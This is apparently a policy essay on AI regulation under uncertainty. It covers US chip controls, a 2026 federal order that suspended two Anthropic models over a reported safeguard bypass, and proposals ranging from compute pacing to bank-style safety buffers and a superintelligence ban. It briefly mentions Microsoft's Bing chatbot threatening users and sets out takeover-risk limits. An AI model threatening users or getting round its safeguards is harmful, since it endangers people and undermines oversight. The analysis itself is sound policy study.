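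The administration has defended both changes as good for American leadership in AI. In January, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) justified the November rule as a way to stop companies from evading existing restrictions. The two policies can be consistent, since the first allows the government to inspect each sale and the second covers use that it had trouble seeing. But they reflect different judgements about whether China's access to American chips is mainly a danger or a source of American influence.

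Even the direction of the controls' long-run effect is in dispute. In an invented example, the controls leave China with 3 fewer units of computing power each year for four years than it would otherwise have had. Meanwhile, Chinese companies that can't buy American chips invest in their own, and from the fifth year China has 2 more units each year than it would have had. After four years, the controls have removed 12 units and look like a success. By the end of the tenth year, the total effect is zero, and after that the controls have increased China's total computing power. The real controls were four years old in October 2026, and an observer in the fourth year couldn't tell this path from one on which the reductions last.

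A government might accept the controls' later drawbacks if it expects the next few years to be decisive, but might not if it expects a long competition. Two governments could therefore agree about every effect of the controls and still disagree about whether to keep them.

China's reaction to the relaxation can be interpreted in two ways. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cites a statement by David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, that China was rejecting the H200. If he was right, the earlier controls may have pushed China towards its own chips, in which case relaxing them came too late. Or China may have wanted to be self-sufficient all along, in which case the controls did less harm than critics claim.

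The use of data centres abroad is similarly ambiguous. Chinese companies would have less reason to rent chips in Malaysia if they could get equally good ones at home, so the practice suggests that the controls restrict them. It also means the controls restrict them less than the US government intended. Italians' use of VPNs is ambiguous in the same way.

The bureau can change its rules quickly, but it can't always reverse their effects. It can't take back H200 chips it has allowed China to buy, or undo the progress of a Chinese chipmaker that grew because American chips were unavailable. The effects of the November rule will take time to appear, because existing data centres have 90 days to obtain licences and the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

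### The order that shut down two models

In June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban included foreigners inside the United States, among them Anthropic employees. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

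Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers to be sure of complying with an order aimed at foreigners. The order therefore had a much larger effect than its wording suggests.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that someone had shown the government a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. By its account, the method largely involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any special method.

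If that is right, the demonstration was weak evidence. Suppose it would succeed with 90 percent of unusually dangerous models and 80 percent of ordinary ones. A regulator that had put the chance that Fable was unusually dangerous at 10 percent should then raise it only to about 11 percent. But Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the danger, and the government may have had evidence that it didn't share. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, so outsiders can't be sure that the order was only about the models.

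The Commerce Department lifted the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) on June 30, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (Willison, 2026). The restriction lasted 18 days, less than the 30 that the June order allows for voluntary testing. But it interrupted work that already depended on a model, including software repairs, whereas a hold before release affects people who are still waiting for one. Some customers may have responded by adding a second supplier or an open-weight model that no government can switch off. If many did, the restriction would have made future ones less effective.

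No one knows whether the shutdown prevented any attack. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would also help the government learn from its decisions, because officials would have to record what they feared and could later check whether they had been right.

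Other, less certain reports suggest wider government control over releases. In late June, Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with approval for each customer. In July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models (republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied to CNBC that the administration approved releases.

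By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing the administration's framework as a "de facto" licensing system. The White House had still not published the framework, so the public couldn't tell which models it covered. A company that fears a letter like the one Anthropic received may also treat a request as an order, so the June shutdown may have affected later releases more than it affected the two models that were shut down.

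### How much can five cases prove?

| Case | Main unknown | Step | What happened next | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's block | Whether ChatGPT broke privacy law | Complete block of one product | Lifted after four weeks | Conflicting estimates for programmers, none for privacy |
| California's SB 53 | How dangerous frontier models are | Duties to disclose and report | Still in force | First public incident summary due in 2027 |
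| EU AI Act | How companies could show compliance | Broad law with staged deadlines | High-risk rules postponed by 12 to 16 months | None yet for the postponed rules |
| US chip controls | Whether they slow China in the long run | Licences for advanced chips | Repeatedly tightened and relaxed | Direction disputed |
| Order to Anthropic | How dangerous a way round the safeguards was | Shutdown of two models | Lifted after 18 days | No public measurement |

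We can't say whether any of these steps was small or forceful without knowing what a fully informed regulator would have done. The shutdown of Anthropic's models looks drastic, but it would have been too weak if the models really had allowed anyone to attack a power grid. SB 53 could be more than the danger justifies, even though it looks mild.

Agencies reversed their decisions much faster than legislatures did. Italy's Garante and the Commerce Department each took less than a month, while the EU needed eight months just to postpone a deadline. Acting quickly limited the damage from any mistake but produced little knowledge, since neither agency set up a way to publicly measure what its restriction achieved. SB 53 is slower to produce results, but it requires companies to create records that someone could study, as Utah's prescription pilot does on a smaller scale.

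Italy's block of ChatGPT is the only one of the five actions with a good comparison group, because neighbouring countries kept access. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable everywhere at once, although a researcher could still compare programmers who had relied on it with those who used a rival model. A researcher studying the chip controls would have to compare China with a hypothetical China that never faced them.

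Even five clear successes would prove little, because at the 95 percent confidence level they would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 55 percent. That calculation also treats the cases as random draws from one kind of intervention, but they involve four governments, several instruments, and dangers ranging from privacy violations to military competition.

Governments also tend to act on unusually alarming evidence. Because such evidence is noisy, the next result will usually look better whatever they do. An agency that restricts a model after its worst test result of the year may therefore credit the restriction with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

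## Which current proposals suit which kind of uncertainty?

Most people in the debate over AI rules agree that nobody knows how dangerous AI will become, but their proposals range from waiting to a ban. Waiting makes most sense if the main unknown is what a rule would do, while slowing AI down makes more sense if it is how fast the danger compounds. A ban makes sense only if a single failure could be irreversible, milder rules wouldn't prevent it, and enough other countries would join.

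### Waiting for harm to appear

Howell recommends that governments write rules for particular uses of AI and find ways to compensate people when harm occurs. In a 2024 essay, the economist John Cochrane argued against regulating AI in advance. He wrote that people have failed to foresee the social effects of new technologies since the printing press, and that regulators often end up serving the industries they oversee.

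Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gave another reason for waiting in a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent, but he worries that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules shape what follows. Limits on openly available models, for example, could leave a few companies with a dangerous amount of power.

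These arguments depend on rules being hard to repeal and on doubt about what they do, including whether they help or harm. Doubt about the size of a rule's effect justifies only a more modest rule, so arguing for no rule at all requires showing that the rule would probably backfire or lock in something worse. Early harms must also be small enough to compensate and similar enough to later ones that regulators can learn from them.

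Compensation is already proving difficult. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four government measures to create a working insurance market. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests requiring insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as the federal government has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. The prices would at least show how far apart the experts are. For a possible loss of $100 billion, a yearly chance of 0.01 percent implies a premium of at least $10 million, and a chance of 1 percent implies at least $1 billion.

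Ball accepts that markets and insurance may not deal with very unlikely catastrophes. In government he worked on rules under which DNA manufacturers screen their orders for dangerous viruses. He opposed California's SB 1047 but supported SB 53 a year later, after new "reasoning" models impressed him, and waiting is easier to defend when its supporters change their minds like this as evidence arrives.

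### Making society harder to damage

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative but expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology. They favour many kinds of defence and call resilience "the most neglected component today". Their view builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet.

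Resilience is most useful when nobody knows where the harm will come from. Suppose there are ten equally likely ways for AI to shut down a hospital. A rule that blocks one of them removes a tenth of the expected loss, while backup systems that halve the damage from any shutdown remove half of it. Backups also work if the attacker uses a foreign model that the rule doesn't cover.

But some dangers leave little to recover with. If one of the ten routes were an engineered pandemic that did 100 times as much damage as each of the others, and the backups did nothing against it, the backups would remove only about 4 percent of the expected loss. The regulator would then need defences against pandemics, such as disease monitoring, or a way to keep models from helping to cause one.

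The case for resilience also depends on defences keeping up with AI. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how it performs on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. If that gap lasts, society has more time to prepare than METR's measurements of faster progress at Anthropic suggest, because much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

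However, slow institutions can still become exposed to AI's risks quickly. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. A water company can connect an AI system in a week but take years to train staff to run the plant without it. Delaying the next model would give the company more time for that training, though supporters of resilience can point out that a delay wouldn't train the staff by itself.

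### Rules that produce evidence

Developers hold much of the evidence that governments are waiting for. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) conclude that "our first regulatory goal must be producing evidence".

*Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with AI, while *process* rules govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Ignorance is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, even though it can be a reason to postpone a substantive one.

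Casper and colleagues list 15 such rules, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, records of computing power, shutdown plans and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union fully met nine of the 15, while Britain and the United States each met one, by having a national AI institute. No country had adopted their proposal to let courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors. Such comparisons would discourage companies from writing empty reports, because a careless report could lose them a lawsuit.

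These rules suit a regulator that doesn't know the present level of risk or which account of the danger is right. They help only if the evidence arrives in time, which depends on what developers must report. Suppose that serious incidents happen independently, twice a year in a dangerous world and once a year in a safer one. Complete reports would take eight to ten years, on average, to favour the right answer by 20 to 1. If there were also 200 minor incidents a year in the dangerous world and 100 in the safer one, reports of those would take about a month. A reporting duty should therefore include near misses, as long as they have the same causes as disasters. California's narrow definition of a critical incident excludes most of this information.

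Critics fear that reporting will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if policymakers found the reports persuasive, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. A more practical problem is that an agency may collect reports for years without the staff to read them or the power to act on them.

### Powers held in reserve

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to build that staff and those powers now but avoid restricting AI much until the need is clear. They would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on this. They argue that AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and that a competent agency takes years to build.

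The proposed measures include outside audits, government testing, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and letting agencies update legal definitions without a new statute. SB 1047's $100 million threshold, for example, would have missed DeepSeek's January 2025 model, because the final training run for its base model reportedly cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold faster than a legislature.

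The plan to prepare now and act later suits a regulator that doesn't know when a danger will arrive or what form it will take. It is much weaker if the government might see the danger and still not act. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a danger that would cause a loss of 100. Restricting AI now costs 5 and prevents the loss. Preparing costs 1, but prevents the loss only if the government later uses its powers in time. Preparing is better than doing nothing if the chance that the government acts in time is above 10 percent, but better than restricting AI now only if that chance is above 60 percent.

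Trigger laws could raise that chance by settling the response in advance. But a government can also misuse powers prepared for an emergency, for example to punish a company it dislikes. Winter and Bullock would limit the powers and have Congress and the White House supervise them. That offers little protection if the White House misuses them, so courts would need a role too. However, governments also intervene without preparation, as the Commerce Department did with its June order to Anthropic. An agency with better information and a narrower power might have done less damage.

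### A speed limit on self-improvement

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. Amodei instead proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader control of the pace of development.

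The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will start with 14 days (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It has also delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. As part of the change, it is moving more than 100 employees to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

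A fixed wait is useful when nobody knows how fast progress will become, because it slows fast progress proportionally more than slow progress. The table shows how much longer each generation of models would take if the wait were simply added to its development time.

| Development time without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 12% longer | 50% longer | 75% longer |
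| 30 days | 47% longer | 200% longer | 300% longer |

The rule has the largest effect if AI greatly speeds up its own development, which is when the danger would grow fastest. The regulator doesn't have to predict whether that will happen. In practice the effect would be smaller, since engineers could keep working with older models during the wait.

Many people distrust a plan that comes from a company it would regulate. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. In October, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) described a confidential draft bill from the company that also set a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The meaning of "threaten" would matter more than either number. The government could block almost any frontier model if a remote possibility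 of harm were enough, but almost none if it had to show that the harm was likely.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey it. A company trying to weaken its own regulation would not usually ask for either. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports both but still considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Large companies can also benefit from a strict law if smaller rivals can't afford to comply, so the most expensive duties should apply only to developers of the most capable models.

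### Adjustable limits on computing power and capability

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes further than Amodei. It describes four options, roughly in order of how much preparation they need:

1. The government temporarily stops companies from improving frontier models, for instance by making them use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Companies must use at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish. The government changes these shares as it measures how capable models are becoming.
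3. Companies may use AI in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Outside assessors estimate the risk from each company, which must stay below a set level.

The second option is a clever way to deal with the difficulty of telling safety research from work that makes models more capable. A company that used the share set aside for safety to improve its models would have to publish the results, which would help its competitors. But requiring too much openness might push companies to study outdated models to avoid revealing their best methods.

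The third option, like Amodei's wait, has more effect if progress is fast. It would also usually give the public access to a model before its developer could use it to automate research. The fourth comes closest to what the regulator cares about, but relies most on judgement. The AI Futures Project admits that companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and that a hostile government could use the assessments against a company it disliked. A fixed share of computing power is easier to apply equally.

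The risk limit also needs to be set carefully. The group's illustrative limit is about a 1 percent risk of AI takeover per month for each of three companies. If all three stayed at that limit for 18 months, the total chance of a takeover would be about 42 percent. If they took 30 months over the same work, it would be about 60 percent, because each extra month allows more risk. A monthly limit can therefore favor faster work, which a limit on the total risk from reaching a given capability would avoid.

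All these plans assume that the main unknown is how fast AI progress will compound, and that developers can use extra time to make AI safer. If they can't, a delay only postpones the danger.

The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead of China's, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it relies partly on American models and methods. The United States could therefore slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close to overtaking it, which is the usual objection to slowing down. A slower pace could even protect the American lead if companies used the time to prevent theft. Still, the group thinks slowing down alone would gain at most about a year, whereas an agreement with China could gain decades. The estimate of the lead is also rough, so a government that slows down because of it needs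 a good way to notice if the estimate is wrong.

### Safety buffers copied from banking

Under Basel III, the international banking standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis, regulators can require banks to hold extra capital (owners' money that absorbs losses) when lending grows unusually fast, and relax that requirement in a downturn. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes something similar for AI systems that developers use internally. *Macroprudential* rules deal with danger that builds up across a whole industry, which checks on single firms can miss.

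In Mehta's design, developers and outside testers report dangerous findings to a government coordinator. The coordinator looks for patterns, such as one method of getting round safeguards that works at two companies, and alerts groups of experts who have prepared their response in advance. A separate set of safety buffers limits how a company may use each model. The first of the three measures behind them estimates how much damage a model could do:

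exposure = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Mehta's example is a research assistant with C at 3 × 10^26 calculations, A at 0.70 and R at 0.15, which multiply to an exposure of about 3.2 × 10^25. The company has revealed only part of what the model can do, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. The regulator uses these higher values and gets 6.4 × 10^25, above the example's threshold of 5 × 10^25 for the strictest tier. Using the higher values gives companies a reason to disclose more about what their models can do.

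The second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. An hour counts for less if the tester depends on the company or has limited access to the model.

| Tester | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own staff | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |

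The strictest tier requires 1,000 hours, but only 588 of the 1,680 count. The institute could make up the missing 412 by working 1,030 more hours with its present access, or 412 with full access, so the company also has a reason to give outsiders more access.

The third measure is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The model scores 0.62, below the required 0.75, so the company must isolate it from most networks, stop it from changing software that other systems use, and pay for an independent evaluation before giving it more users or tools.

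These requirements would tighten for the whole industry when a *Capability Surge Index* rose. The index tracks how fast the largest developers' combined exposure is growing, along with test results that indicate danger and scores on standard tasks. The regulator would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide how.

Mehta's exposure measure is flawed because it scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system anyone has built. If a rival builds a system that is twice as autonomous, the research assistant's exposure falls by half and the assistant leaves the strictest tier, although nothing about it has changed. If every company doubles the autonomy of its models, the scores stay the same, so this part of the index doesn't reflect the increase. A fixed scale would avoid the problem.

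Companies would also try to improve their scores without reducing the danger. Banks did this by choosing favourable assumptions when they calculated their own risks. Basel regulators responded with a rule that a bank's own figure can't fall below 72.5 percent of the standard one. Mehta similarly proposes that developers publish both their own estimate and a standard one.

The design suits a regulator that doesn't know how long a surge will last or whether separate companies are building up the same weakness. But it needs fairly good measurements, and Mehta acknowledges the criticism that its scores are "estimates layered on estimates". It also has no equivalent of a central bank's emergency lending if the buffers fail.

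### Would buffers make every company react at once?

Bank capital rules can make a crisis worse by forcing many banks to shed assets at the same time. A bank with assets of 100 and capital of 8 just meets a requirement to hold capital worth 8 percent of its assets. If it loses 2, its remaining capital of 6 can support assets of only 75, so it must raise new capital or shed 23 of its remaining 98 in assets. When many banks shed assets, prices fall and cause more losses.

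In a 2016 study, Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Paul Wachtel measured a related effect in Germany. After the 2008 crisis began, capital requirements rose by about half a percentage point for loans whose requirements depended on banks' own risk models. Banks cut these loans by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than loans with fixed requirements. Capital buffers that build up in good times and shrink in bad ones can reduce this effect.

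An AI company that stops work doesn't harm its rivals in the way that a bank selling its assets does. Reacting together even has an advantage, because no company loses its place in the race by slowing down. The greater danger is a cycle of stops and rushes. Suppose capabilities normally grow by 10 units a quarter, and a breakthrough would raise this to 20 for good. A rule reduces growth by *b* units for each unit by which last quarter's growth was above 10:

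growth = 20 − b × (last quarter's growth − 10)

| Rule | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | 20 | 15 | 17.5 | 16.3 | 16.9 |
| b = 1 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| b = 1, using the average of the last two quarters | 20 | 15 | 12.5 | 16.3 | 15.6 |

The weaker rule steadies growth, while the stronger one makes companies stop and start together because the regulator relaxes it after each quiet quarter, just before the next rush. A regulator that intends the weaker rule but underestimates its effect by half gets the stronger one, so uncertainty about the rule's effect again favors attenuation. Averaging over two quarters dampens the cycle but slows the first response. To handle this trade-off, Mehta would use averages to set the basic requirement and tighten it immediately after a dangerous test result.

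The model leaves out the possibility that companies would see the index rising and hurry to finish projects before the rules tightened. Companies would also need the same outside testers at the same time. If five companies were each 412 hours short, they would need 2,060 hours from independent experts with full access, but the national institute in Mehta's example supplied 80. The regulator could reduce both problems by tightening the rules in small, announced steps and basing part of each company's requirement on its own record. It should also train more testers before it needs them.

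### A ban on superintelligence

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Newsweek reported in December that Sanders had since called AI a "national emergency". Reason magazine objects that the bill would criminalise today's AI, and reports that Casar now wants the next Congress to prioritise a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

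A ban is the natural choice under a strong precautionary principle. For a regulator that compares expected losses, the case for a ban depends on how likely other countries are to join. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000, and a ban itself causes a loss of 30. If other countries join, the chance of catastrophe falls to 1 percent. If they don't, one of them builds the same system later, and the chance falls only to 9 percent. The ban is better than doing nothing if the chance that others join is above 25 percent. Now suppose the regulator could instead slow development, which causes a loss of 5 and cuts the risk to 8 percent whatever other countries do. Slowing development is better than the ban unless the chance that others join is above about 44 percent.

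Supporters can reply that other governments are more likely to join if the United States goes first. The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow voluntarily, because China also wants AI to be safe. Nobody has good evidence for how likely this is, even though the choice between a ban and a slower pace may depend on it.

People who distrust regulators might also prefer a ban, because it seems to require less skill than a system of audits and risk scores. Cochrane's doubts about regulators could therefore support the opposite of what he recommends. But a ban also needs a definition of what it prohibits. Under Casar's narrower version, inspectors would have to decide when a programmer's use of AI counts as AI building better AI, at companies where AI already writes most of the code.

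A ban could also outlast the danger. Mehta proposes *sunset clauses*, under which a regulator's powers end unless the legislature renews them. These protect against a bad rule that nobody repeals, but they can also end a good one because legislators can't agree. Suppose a rule has a 60 percent chance of still being needed in five years. Ending it would cause a loss of 40 units if it is still needed, and keeping it would cause a loss of 20 if it isn't. If Congress is deadlocked, the expected loss is 24 under automatic expiry and 8 under automatic renewal, so the rule should continue by default. If the chance that it is still needed is only 20 percent, the expected losses are 8 and 16, so it should expire by default. As long as deadlock is equally likely whether or not the rule is still needed, the chance of deadlock affects how much the choice of default matters but not which default is better.
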